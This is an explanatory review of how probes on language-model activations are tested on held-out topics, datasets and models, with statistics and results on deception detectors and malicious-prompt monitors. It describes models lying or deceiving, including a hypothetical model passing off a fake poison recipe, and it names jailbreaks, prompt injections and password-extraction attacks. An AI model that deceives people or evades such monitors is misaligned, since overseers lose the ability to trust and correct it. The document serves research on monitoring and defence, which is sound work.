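# Testing probes of language-model internals on held-out topics, datasets, prompts and models

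## What probes are and how they are tested

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts some property of the text or of the model's behaviour, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model is lying. Researchers use probes to study what information a model contains internally and to build monitors, which flag behaviour for review. Probes take little compute to train and run, and they often score almost perfectly on test examples from the same sources as their training data. The same probes often do much worse on a topic, dataset or model version that was absent from training. Researchers now also study how to test probes and what they can conclude from a good test result.

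### Fitting a probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used two models of about seven billion parameters, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation.

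Fitting a probe starts with labelled texts, such as statements marked true or false. The researcher runs each text through the model without changing it and records the activation at one chosen layer and token. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B, at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. They chose that region after swapping activations between a true and a false prompt and seeing which swaps changed the model's "true" or "false" answer. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) built detectors for malicious prompts from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token of the user's message.

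A linear probe turns the recorded activation h, with its d entries, into a score:

s(h) = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along that direction an example lies. Logistic regression converts each score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The other common method needs no optimisation. It subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from the average activation of the positive ones and uses the difference as w.

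Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature varies along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression misses the truth direction because it tilts w away from the unrelated feature to widen the gap between the classes, while the difference of means does not tilt. In their experiments the two methods were about equally accurate, including on datasets the probes had not seen, but interventions along the difference-of-means direction changed the model's outputs more. For test data from the same distribution as the training data, they recommend multiplying the difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which brings back a tilt.

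The last step is to set a threshold score above which the probe flags an example. A natural default for logistic regression is s = 0, where the predicted probability is one half, but someone running a monitor will usually want a higher threshold to reduce false alarms.

The choice of layer and token can substantially change a probe's accuracy, and Fomin found no setting that was best for every dataset. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a probe trained on the other datasets reached 65% accuracy at the last token before the model's reply and 43% at the last token of the user's message. On LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, accuracy was 29% at the last token before the reply and 71% at the last token of the user's message.

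### Scoring a probe

Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of the threshold. It depends on the mix of classes. If one reply in a hundred is deceptive, a probe that never flags anything is 99% accurate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of positive examples that score above a threshold set so that only a chosen share of negative examples, say 1%, exceed it.

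These measures can disagree badly. Suppose a deception probe scores five honest and five deceptive replies, and then scores ten replies from a new dataset in which every score is 4 points higher.

| | Original dataset | New dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores of honest replies | −3, −2.5, −2, −1, 1 | 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 |
| Scores of deceptive replies | 0.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 4 | 4.5, 6, 6.5, 7, 8 |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
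| Accuracy, threshold 0 | 90% | 50% |
| False alarms, threshold 1.2 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Deceptive replies caught, threshold 1.2 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In both datasets, 24 of the 25 honest–deceptive pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is the same. But every reply in the new dataset scores above 0, so a threshold of 0 flags all ten. The threshold of 1.2, which gave no false alarms in the original dataset, now flags four of the five honest replies. Scores can shift like this when the new texts share some feature, such as a different language or a longer system prompt, that adds the same vector c to every activation. Every score then changes by w · c, and the ranking stays the same.

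Resetting the threshold would fix the problem, but that takes labelled examples from the new dataset, which the operator of a deployed monitor may not have. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports a similar case with a fake-news classifier that works on text alone. On topics absent from training, its average precision, which does not depend on a threshold, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall at the deployed threshold, collapsed, partly because positive cases were rarer in the new topics. AUROC also does not measure whether a predicted probability of 0.9 means a 90% chance, a limitation that *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) stresses for high-stakes decisions.

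Recall at a 1% false positive rate is closer to what an operator needs to know, but it is sensitive to how the tester sets the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at that rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving replicated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the released code that calibrated the threshold. After they corrected it, recall was 73.2%.

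An AUROC below 0.5 means that the ranking is inverted. At 0.1, a positive example outscores a negative one only one time in ten. The activations still carry the information, since reversing the sign of w would give 0.9, but knowing to reverse it requires labels from the new data. Marks and Tegmark plotted activations for statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In LLaMA-2-13B, the true statements separated from the false ones in opposite directions in the two sets, so a probe fitted to one set would tend to rank the other backwards. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, both sets separated along a common direction. Their explanation is that a prominent feature can correlate positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in another. Inversions can also appear within a single model as its context changes. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically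 over a conversation* (2026) reports that factual and non-factual answers swapped places along a factuality direction during a conversation about consciousness.

### Truth, deception, harmfulness and refusal

Safety researchers have fitted probes to several properties that are easy to confuse, including truth and deception. Truth is a property of a statement, whoever wrote it, while deception is something the model does. Marks and Tegmark restrict truth to simple, uncontroversial facts, such as which country a city is in. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. Their definition excludes mistakes, hallucinations, and statements that the model knows are false but makes without intending to deceive.

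Many studies test for lying rather than deception. Lying requires only that the model says something it believes to be false, so these studies also need a test of what the model believes. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) counts a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answers the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. A false answer in a game that calls for one meets the definition of a lie without deceiving anyone who is playing. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, for example, Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 99.0% of a set of factual questions correctly with an empty context and 11.8% in an "opposite day" context.

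Harmfulness is a property of the user's request, while refusal is a property of the model's response. For example, a user might ask for a poison recipe within a role-play meant to get around the model's safety training (a jailbreak), and the model might pass off a recipe it knows will not work as a real one. The request is harmful, the model has not refused, the recipe is false, and the reply is deceptive. If the model had given the same recipe by mistake, only the deception label would change. If it had given a working recipe, its statements would be true and its reply honest, but the request would be just as harmful.

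Models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so the harmfulness and refusal labels mostly coincide in ordinary training data. A probe trained on "harmfulness" may therefore detect refusal instead. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues examined harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. The activations clustered by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the user's instruction, but by whether the model refused at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. Moving the probe by a few tokens can thus change which property it detects. The separation may also depend on training, since *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method designed to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions.

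### What to hold out

A group is a set of examples that share a source or a construction, and it can be defined at several levels, such as topic or dataset. The true/false statements of Azaria and Mitchell fall into six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Examples from one dataset usually have more in common than examples on one topic, since texts collected by one procedure tend to share formatting and length as well as subject matter. Fomin's benchmark contains 17 datasets, six of them entirely malicious and five entirely benign.

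A prompt family is a set of instructions or framings that bring about the behaviour under study. Cooney and colleagues evaluated lie detectors with 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. They tuned the detectors on ten other prompts of each kind, paired with different trivia questions. Researchers can also hold out a kind of lie. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained their detector on lies that GPT-3.5 was instructed to tell, then tested it on sycophantic lies, which pander to a user's mistaken view, and on lies told to make a sale.

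One detector was also tested on unfamiliar models, which was possible because it uses a model's yes/no answers to follow-up questions and needs no activations. An activation probe's weights refer to the coordinates of one model's activations and have no meaning in an unrelated model. Testing a probe on a held-out model version therefore usually means testing it on a fine-tuned or updated variant of the model that supplied the training activations.

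A random split ignores all of these boundaries. Applied to the 6,084 statements in the six-topic collection, it would put sentences about cities in both the training set and the test set, and the result would tend to overstate performance on a subject the probe had never met. A group-level holdout keeps every example from the test group out of training and tuning. In leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO), the tester repeats this for each dataset Dᵢ in the collection D:

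LODOᵢ = Metric(probe trained on D without Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ)

Researchers have tested probes on held-out groups almost since this literature began. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. Its accuracy averaged 71% for one language model and 83% for the other. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reused their classifier design and kept six folds, but drew the folds at random across topics, so it did not test the classifier on held-out topics.

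In ordinary machine-learning usage, "held-out test set" covers both kinds of test, so readers can't tell from the phrase alone which one a paper ran. It also matters what is held out. Fomin compares leaving out one dataset (LODO) with leaving out a whole category of attack. When only one dataset is left out, the training data may still include other examples of the same kind of attack. Tuning can also undo a holdout without anyone noticing. For one of Azaria and Mitchell's models, average accuracy on unseen topics ranged from 64% to 71% depending on the layer, so a researcher who used those scores to choose the layer would be using the held-out topics to build the probe.

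### What a good score can support

A good score shows, at minimum, that the property is decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the activations. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes probing as estimating the mutual information between activations and a property, and warns that it doesn't show whether the model uses that information. Probes recover a surprising amount even from networks with random weights. One check that Belinkov reviews is the control task, in which the researcher assigns labels at random, trains a second probe on them, and subtracts its performance from that of the real one. A probe that does nearly as well on random labels is memorising. Other researchers trained models on data where a property was useless for the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict it.

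Saying that a model represents a concept is a stronger claim than saying that a probe can detect it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. In Harding's example, a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher might explain the error by saying that the model took "waltzes" for a verb, which makes sense only if something inside the model can represent a part of speech and do so incorrectly. Philosophers disagree about the last criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it but keeps a nearly identical condition about information and a closely related one about use. On either account, a probe score is not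 enough, and the researcher has to intervene on the activations to find out whether they affect what the model does.

To call a probe a dependable monitor is to predict that, with a threshold fixed today, it will catch enough cases and raise few enough false alarms on text that nobody has labelled yet. This prediction can hold even if the probe does not track the concept it is named after. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. Under the "weak hope", a detector is useful alongside other auditing tools even if it picks up only something correlated with lying. Under the "strong hope", it supports high-confidence claims about what a model believes, such as a claim, with probability of at least 95%, that the model does not believe it has a certain goal.

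A probe that relies on a shortcut, meaning a feature that happens to predict the label, can be a good monitor as long as the shortcut holds in deployment. A model may also meet all of Harding's criteria for representing deception, yet a probe along the right direction will still produce many false alarms if its scores have drifted upward by 4.

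## The statistical case for holding out whole groups

A random split cannot expose a shortcut based on a feature that a whole dataset shares. Suppose a researcher trains a detector for malicious prompts on ten datasets of 100 prompts each. Five contain only attacks and five contain only harmless requests, and each has its own layout, such as emails with subject lines or numbered exam questions. A classifier that recognises only the layouts can learn which label goes with each one. Because a random split puts every layout in both the training and the test set, this classifier scores 100% on the test set.

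If the researcher holds out one of the attack datasets instead, the classifier has no training examples with that dataset's layout. It can rely only on the mix of labels in the training data, now five harmless datasets to four malicious ones, so it labels every new prompt harmless and gets them all wrong. Holding out a harmless dataset makes malicious the majority label, so the classifier is wrong again and scores 0% in all ten folds. Weighting the two classes equally in training, as Fomin does, removes the majority and leaves the classifier at chance, so the 100% score did not predict accuracy on an eleventh dataset with or without weighting.

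Real collections come close to this. Eleven of Fomin's 17 datasets contain a single class, and a linear classifier trained on the model's final-layer activations identified a prompt's source dataset 89.1% of the time. A probe trained to detect attacks could therefore have used the source dataset as a shortcut, though it might still have learned something better.

The problem can also arise when datasets contain more than one class. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays. In the Italian collection, 775 of the 806 essays were at two adjacent levels out of five, so a probe that recognised Italian could narrow the level to those two for nearly every essay. When the researchers held out whole collections, average agreement with the human ratings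 fell from 0.587 to 0.379, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Where the protocol comes from

Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem since at least 2011 under the name of domain generalisation. A domain is a group, such as one hospital's scans or one style of picture. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven image collections, hiding one domain at a time. Once all the methods were carefully implemented and tuned, ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training examples, did as well as the methods designed for unseen domains. The paper also describes choosing settings by leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, which means training once without each training domain and keeping the settings with the highest average score on the domains left out. Fomin's LODO applies the same procedure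 to datasets, but uses it to estimate performance.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets divided into groups that occur in real applications, such as hospitals, wildlife cameras and code repositories. Their tumour classifier was 93.2% accurate on new images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but 70.3% on images from another hospital.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews from 17 fields that found errors in a total of 329 papers. Every field had a problem with leakage, which they define as a spurious relationship between inputs and labels that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. In one histopathology study, images from the same patients appeared in both the training and the test set, although the study's claim was about new patients.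 Kapoor and Narayanan count such overlap as leakage unless the scientific claim is about data with the same dependence. By that rule, a random split over ten datasets is a fair test of a claim about further examples from those datasets but a poor test of a claim about malicious prompts in general.

### What 1,000 examples are worth

Dependence within groups also makes scores less certain than they look. Prompts from one dataset often share an author or a template, and a probe that gets one of them wrong tends to get similar ones wrong for the same reason. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) built short stories about blame from templates of eight scenario types. Stories of one type share backgrounds and wording, so they tested their probes on each type after training on the other seven.

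Statisticians who survey patients by clinic or pupils by class have a standard correction. Let ρ be the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

ρ = s_b² / (s_b² + s_w²)

Here s_b² is the variance between groups and s_w² the variance within them. ρ is also the correlation between two examples from the same group. The average of m examples from one group has a variance built from m² pairs. In m of them an example is paired with itself, which contributes the full variance σ², and in the other m(m − 1) two different examples contribute ρσ² each. Dividing the sum by m² gives

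Var(group average) = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent examples would give a variance of σ²/m, so the bracket is the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* calls this factor the design effect and notes that it assumes groups of equal size. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

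If 1,000 test prompts fall into 10 groups of 100 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the prompts carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. If the probe's accuracy is 90%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, compared with 2 if the groups are ignored.

Collecting more prompts from the same sources barely helps. With 1,000 prompts in each of the 10 groups, the effective sample size is still 33, because it cannot exceed the number of groups divided by ρ. Spreading the original 1,000 prompts over 20 groups raises the effective sample size to 64.

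The grouping makes no difference when ρ = 0, and each group counts as a single example when ρ = 1. *Please Reach Out* (2026), an evaluation of how language models respond when users disclose mental-health problems, works as if ρ = 1. Its test prompts rephrase the same questionnaire items several times, so it averages the results within each of 42 symptoms and runs its statistical tests on those averages.

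A value of 0.3 is fairly high. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most measured values between 0 and 0.20, with a wide range. Fomin's 17 held-out accuracies imply about 0.17, if each classification counts as 1 when right and 0 when wrong. Even at that value, the benchmark's 105,000 prompts provide only about as much information as 100 independent ones, though this estimate is rough because the datasets range from 400 prompts to 15,000. Fomin gives the pooled AUROC under LODO as 0.912, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915. The method used for that interval treats every prompt as independent, so the interval applies to more prompts from the same 17 datasets. The variation among the 17 accuracies is a better guide to results on other datasets. Their mean is 80.6%, with a 95% interval of about 72% to 89% based on that variation.

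### What a few groups can prove

Suppose the tester sets a pass mark in advance, say 80% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, and the probe passes on every held-out group. How often might it still fail on a new one? If a share p of all groups would fail, the chance of drawing k groups without meeting a failure is (1 − p)^k. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

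p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Groups tested, all passed | Upper bound on the share that would fail |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 17 | 16% |
| 28 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

For larger numbers of groups, 3/k is close enough. With ten groups, a single failure raises the bound from 26% to 39%.

Few studies test enough groups to support a strong conclusion by this standard. Azaria and Mitchell had six topics, so even success on all six would not have ruled out a failure rate as high as 39% on other topics. The tumour dataset in WILDS has only one test hospital. LODO also doesn't quite meet the formula's conditions, because it trains a different probe for each fold and the training sets overlap heavily.

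The bound also requires the tested groups to be a random sample of the groups the probe will later be used on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state this assumption as a "meta-distribution" from which both training and test domains come. To satisfy it, someone would need to list all the kinds of prompt a monitor will face and draw from that list at random. In practice, researchers use public datasets, whose makers often follow one another's methods. Fomin warns that LODO understates the performance drop in deployment when the datasets share a methodology. AdvBench and HarmBench, for instance, both consist largely of direct harmful requests. When Fomin left both out of training at once instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell by a further 26.5 percentage points.

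Held-out groups can also be selected for being hard. For WILDS, Koh and colleagues chose only datasets on which performance dropped, and left out others, such as a sentiment task across product categories, where it hardly dropped. The average drop in WILDS is therefore no guide to the drop on a typical new domain. Attackers also don't sample at random, since they keep the attacks that succeed.

### Mean, pooled and worst-group scores

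A held-out-group test produces one score per group, and different ways of summarizing those scores can give very different impressions of the probe. Fomin's probe averages 81.8% if every prompt counts equally and 80.6% if every dataset does, but it gets 42.8% on HarmBench, its worst dataset. The two averages are close despite this uneven performance because the probe's weak datasets include both large and small ones.

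Averaging accuracy over single-class datasets also mixes two kinds of error. On an all-malicious dataset, accuracy is recall, and on an all-benign one, it is the share of prompts that raise no false alarm. A probe that flagged everything would score 100% on six of Fomin's datasets and 0% on five.

AUROC requires both classes, so a researcher with many single-class datasets has to pool the held-out predictions into one ranking. About 98% of the malicious–benign pairs in Fomin's pooled figure come from two different datasets, and therefore from probes trained on different folds, so the result depends on whether those probes' scores are comparable. In the example of the ten layouts, the classifier's estimate that a prompt is malicious is 4/9 whenever the held-out dataset is malicious and 5/9 whenever it is harmless. The pooled AUROC is 0, which looks like a perfectly inverted detector, although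 the classifier cannot distinguish between any two prompts in the same fold. Pooling can also make a detector look better than it is on some datasets. Fomin's pooled AUROC is 0.912, but within the six mixed datasets AUROC ranges from 0.994 down to 0.655 on BIPIA, a set of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables.

Koh and colleagues report average performance when the test groups are new, and performance on the worst group when the model has seen every group in training and should work for all of them. The two measures differed widely for a classifier of toxic online comments, which was 92.2% accurate on average but 56.0% accurate on its worst group, with groups defined by the demographic a comment mentions and whether the comment is toxic. When a monitor faces adversaries, performance on the worst group also matters for new groups, because an attacker who finds a weak spot will keep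 using it.

The worst group's score is noisy. If a probe were 90% accurate on each of 20 groups and was tested on 50 examples from each, the lowest of the 20 scores would typically be about 82%. For product reviews by more than a thousand reviewers, Koh and colleagues use the score of the reviewer at the 10th percentile instead of the worst. A table of every group's score and size lets readers choose which summary to use.

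### Leakage across the boundary

Holding out a group helps only if nothing from it reaches the probe by another route, most obviously through duplicate prompts. Fomin found that 10.5% of the benchmark's prompts, all of them harmless, appear in more than one dataset. LODO does not remove these duplicates. When one instruction dataset is the test set, copies of its prompts can remain in the training data as part of another dataset, so the held-out scores on harmless prompts are probably a little too high.

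Near-copies are harder to find than exact copies. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trains probes to predict whether a small reasoning model will answer correctly. Kirin's earlier work built several rows from each source item and split the rows at random, so rows from the same item ended up in both training and test sets, which inflated the results. The new paper keeps all answers to a question on one side of the split and computes confidence intervals by resampling questions rather than answers.

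A test that looks like a group holdout can have the same problem. In one standard collection of rotated handwritten digits, each angle of rotation is a domain, but the usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits to every angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard this as leaking test data and give each angle its own digits. A deception study has the same flaw if it holds out a system prompt but asks the same trivia questions under every prompt, so it matters that Cooney and colleagues used different questions for tuning. Yu and colleagues wrote their stories in both Chinese and English, and trained separate probes for each language so that no test story had its translation in the training data.

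Information from the held-out data also leaks into a probe's setup when researchers use held-out scores to choose the layer, prompt or threshold. Fomin chose the layer for the Gemma and Qwen models by their LODO accuracy, so their held-out scores are somewhat optimistic. For Llama-3.1-8B, where Fomin kept the final layer as a default, average accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across seven combinations of layer and token. The best threshold varied by dataset, from a predicted probability of 0.01 to 0.73. Using the best threshold for the pooled held-out data would have raised the F1 score from 0.793 to 0.848, but an operator could not have known it in advance.

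Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this oracle selection and ask researchers to label it and to limit how often they consult the test domain. Researchers can avoid it by repeating the holdout inside the training data. With 17 datasets, the researcher sets one aside, chooses the layer and threshold by leaving out each of the other 16 in turn, and only then scores the probe on the one set aside. That takes 272 fits for each candidate layer, which is practical for a linear probe. Koh and colleagues need fewer fits because they reserve some groups for tuning and others for the final test. They found that tuning on unseen groups worked as well as or better than tuning on ones seen in training, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the reverse on their image collections, which have far fewer domains.

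Even small leaks can change the answer to a scientific question. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers on predicting civil wars and found errors in four, the same four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. None of the errors could be found just by reading the papers, and correcting them removed almost all of the complex models' advantage.

### Choosing the groups

A sceptic can object that a tester can make any probe fail by picking a strange enough group. A probe trained on English trivia will probably do badly on encrypted Finnish, but that result would teach us little. Koh and colleagues agree that models "cannot be expected to generalize to arbitrary distribution shifts". They also warn that a held-out group may be harder in itself. Their example is a program that counts wheat heads in photographs, trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. Heads are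 harder to pick out where wheat grows more densely, whatever the training data.

A model may score poorly on a held-out group because it never trained on that group or because the group is harder to predict. WILDS separates these explanations by comparing a model trained without the group to one trained on a mixture that includes part of it, with both scored on the same kind of test data. The wheat detector scored 49.6% without North American training images and 63.3% with them, so much of its trouble came from the change of continent. When the task was to predict which pedestrians stopped by New York police were carrying weapons, training on the worst-served groups did not help, which WILDS attributes to noisier records for those groups.

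In Fomin's results, a probe's accuracy on deepset was 77.7% with the dataset held out and 80.2% with it in training. This suggests that the dataset is hard, although the second figure rests on only 116 prompts. On jayavibhav, accuracy was 69.1% with the dataset held out and 94.5% with it in training, so most of the loss there comes from holding the dataset out.

This comparison deals with difficulty, but which groups are fair to hold out depends on the claim. A company monitoring one customer-service assistant with a fixed system prompt may need to hold out only later weeks of conversation. Someone who claims that a probe detects deception has to hold out whole kinds of deception. They should name those kinds before seeing any scores, because a tester who chooses them afterwards can pick ones that make the probe look good or bad.

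## The same probes scored on random and held-out-dataset splits

A researcher can measure how much a random split overstates performance by keeping the probe fixed and changing only the split. Fomin did this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract hidden information such as a password, and prompt injections, which try to override the instructions a model is following. Some injections are indirect, placed in emails, tool outputs or other material that the model processes for a user. Two datasets share a system prompt, so Fomin merged them and ran LODO on 17.

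The random-split test was five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the prompts serves once as the test set. The scores are pooled AUROCs.

| Model | Cross-validation | LODO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points, though the rounded scores for the smallest model imply 16.9. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe ranked 0.4% of malicious–benign pairs wrongly in cross-validation and 8.8% under LODO, or 22 times as many. All four models' probes scored within 0.003 of each other in cross-validation, which gave no sign that they would differ under LODO. A probe on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B had a LODO AUROC of 0.910, about the same as on the 8B model.

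Fomin compared accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B for each of the six datasets that come with official test splits. When the training data included other prompts from the same source, the probe was 99.5% accurate on Mosscap, a set of password-extraction attempts, and 99.2% on the Enron emails. When those datasets were held out, its accuracy was 79.4% and 82.6%. The gaps range from 1.2 points on safeguard to 25.4 on jayavibhav. The two accuracies come from different samples of each dataset, so the smallest gaps mean little, but sampling noise can't explain a 20-point gap on thousands of prompts.

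The datasets that a probe fails on also vary from model to model. InjecAgent is a set of attacks hidden in tool responses. The held-out probe detected 98.9% of these attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, none on Qwen-3.5-2B, and either 28.7% or 64.8% on Llama-3.3-70B, depending on the layer. A good held-out result on one model is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work on another.

### Single-class datasets and pooled scores

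AUROC is undefined on the 11 datasets that contain only one class, which is why Fomin pools the predictions. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, split a pooled AUROC into its parts, much as *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) had done earlier:

AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × AUROCᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (Pᵢ × Nⱼ) / (P × N)

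Here AUROCᵢⱼ is the probability that a malicious prompt from dataset i scores above a benign prompt from dataset j. Pᵢ is the number of malicious prompts in dataset i, Nⱼ is the number of benign prompts in dataset j, and P and N are the totals. Only the terms with i = j compare prompts from the same dataset. In Sudjianto and Liu's example of six cases in two groups, the pooled AUROC is 0.889 even though ranking within one group is no better than chance.

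In Fomin's benchmark, pairs from the same dataset (i = j) carry only about 2% of the weight in the pooled AUROC. A probe that guessed at random within every mixed dataset but ranked all pairs from different datasets correctly would have a pooled AUROC of 0.99. On a random split, a classifier that scored each prompt only by the share of malicious prompts in its source dataset would have an AUROC of 0.974, given the sizes of the datasets. The probe's cross-validation AUROC of 0.996 is therefore poor evidence that it detects attacks.

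The LODO score is more trustworthy, because recognising sources does not help when the source is new. But pooling can also raise or lower this score. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, point out that merging scores from different folds penalises a method that ranks well within each fold if its scores are not on the same scale across folds. The ten-layout classifier had a pooled AUROC of 0 for another reason, which is that holding out one class tilts the training data towards the other. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) measured this error in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. On random data, where a fair test would give 0.5, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23. They correct the error by keeping the class balance the same in every training set. Fomin's class weights have a similar effect, so the error probably changes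 the 0.912 only slightly.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) tested a detector of unsupported claims on text from six language models, and pooling the text inflated the detector's score. The pooled AUROC was 0.028 higher than the average of the six per-model AUROCs. The rate of unsupported claims ranged from 9.3% for one model to 55.8% for another, so a detector can raise its pooled AUROC by giving higher scores to all the text from the less reliable models.

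Fomin checked this by comparing cross-validation with LODO on mixed datasets alone. On five of them, the average accuracy gap, weighted by dataset size, was 12.5 points. Fomin reports that including the sixth, BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, raises the average to 41.1 points, but that figure is inconsistent with the main results. The held-out probe was 63.1% accurate on BIPIA, so the gap there cannot exceed 36.9 points and the weighted average cannot exceed about 21. The 12.5-point figure is more believable, since the four mixed datasets with official test splits have an average gap of 11.8 points. Single-class datasets therefore do not account for the whole drop. The check uses accuracy at a fixed threshold, so it can't distinguish a probe that ranks examples badly from one whose scores have only shifted.

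### Five probe designs on 29 datasets

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the LODO test on Llama-3.1-8B with 29 datasets and five probe designs. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 in cross-validation. Only seven of the datasets contain both classes, and for those the paper reports both the mean of the per-dataset LODO AUROCs and the pooled AUROC. The accuracy column covers all 29 datasets.

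| Probe design | Mean AUROC | Pooled AUROC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, last token of the user's message | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5% |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 | 80.0% |
| Small neural network, average over all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8% |
| Attention, weighted average over all tokens | 0.918 | 0.810 | 81.0% |
| MultiMax, highest-scoring tokens | 0.879 | 0.839 | 82.1% |

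A different probe performs best in each column. The neural network is within two points of the linear probe that averages 16 tokens on mean AUROC, but about ten points below it on pooled AUROC. David and colleagues attribute the larger gap in pooled AUROC to scores that are not comparable across folds, the problem Forman and Scholz describe.

The choice of held-out dataset affected accuracy far more than the choice of probe. Accuracy varied across datasets with a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, while the five probe designs were less than five points apart on average. All five flagged more than 97% of one set of harmless conversations in which an assistant uses tools. Researchers would probably learn more from testing on another ten datasets than from testing another probe design.

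The 29 datasets include all 18 of Fomin's, and Fomin is a co-author, so this is not an independent replication. It still gives a hint about whether adding training datasets helps. The two papers share five mixed datasets, and with the wider collection the linear probe did better on two of them and worse on three. On BIPIA its accuracy fell from 63.1% in the earlier paper to 40.4%. The papers fitted their linear probes differently, so the extra data may not have caused the drop, but there is no sign of a general improvement.

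### Coefficient retention

Fomin also tried to identify the features responsible for the gap. A single entry of an activation usually mixes several unrelated concepts, so Fomin first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder. This separate network re-describes each activation using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The one for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, with about 47 active on a typical token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as role-play or email formatting.

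A linear probe trained on these features gives each feature j a weight wⱼ. Fomin retrains the probe without each dataset i in turn, calls the new weight wⱼ^(−i), and defines the feature's retention as

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ^(−i) / wⱼ

In this example with three datasets, both features start with the same weight.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight with all datasets | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Weight without dataset 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
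| Weight without dataset 2 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight without dataset 3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Retention | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The probe relies on feature A whichever dataset is left out. Nearly all of feature B's weight comes from dataset 2, so feature B probably won't help on a new dataset. The ratio is negative if the weight changes sign in any fold.

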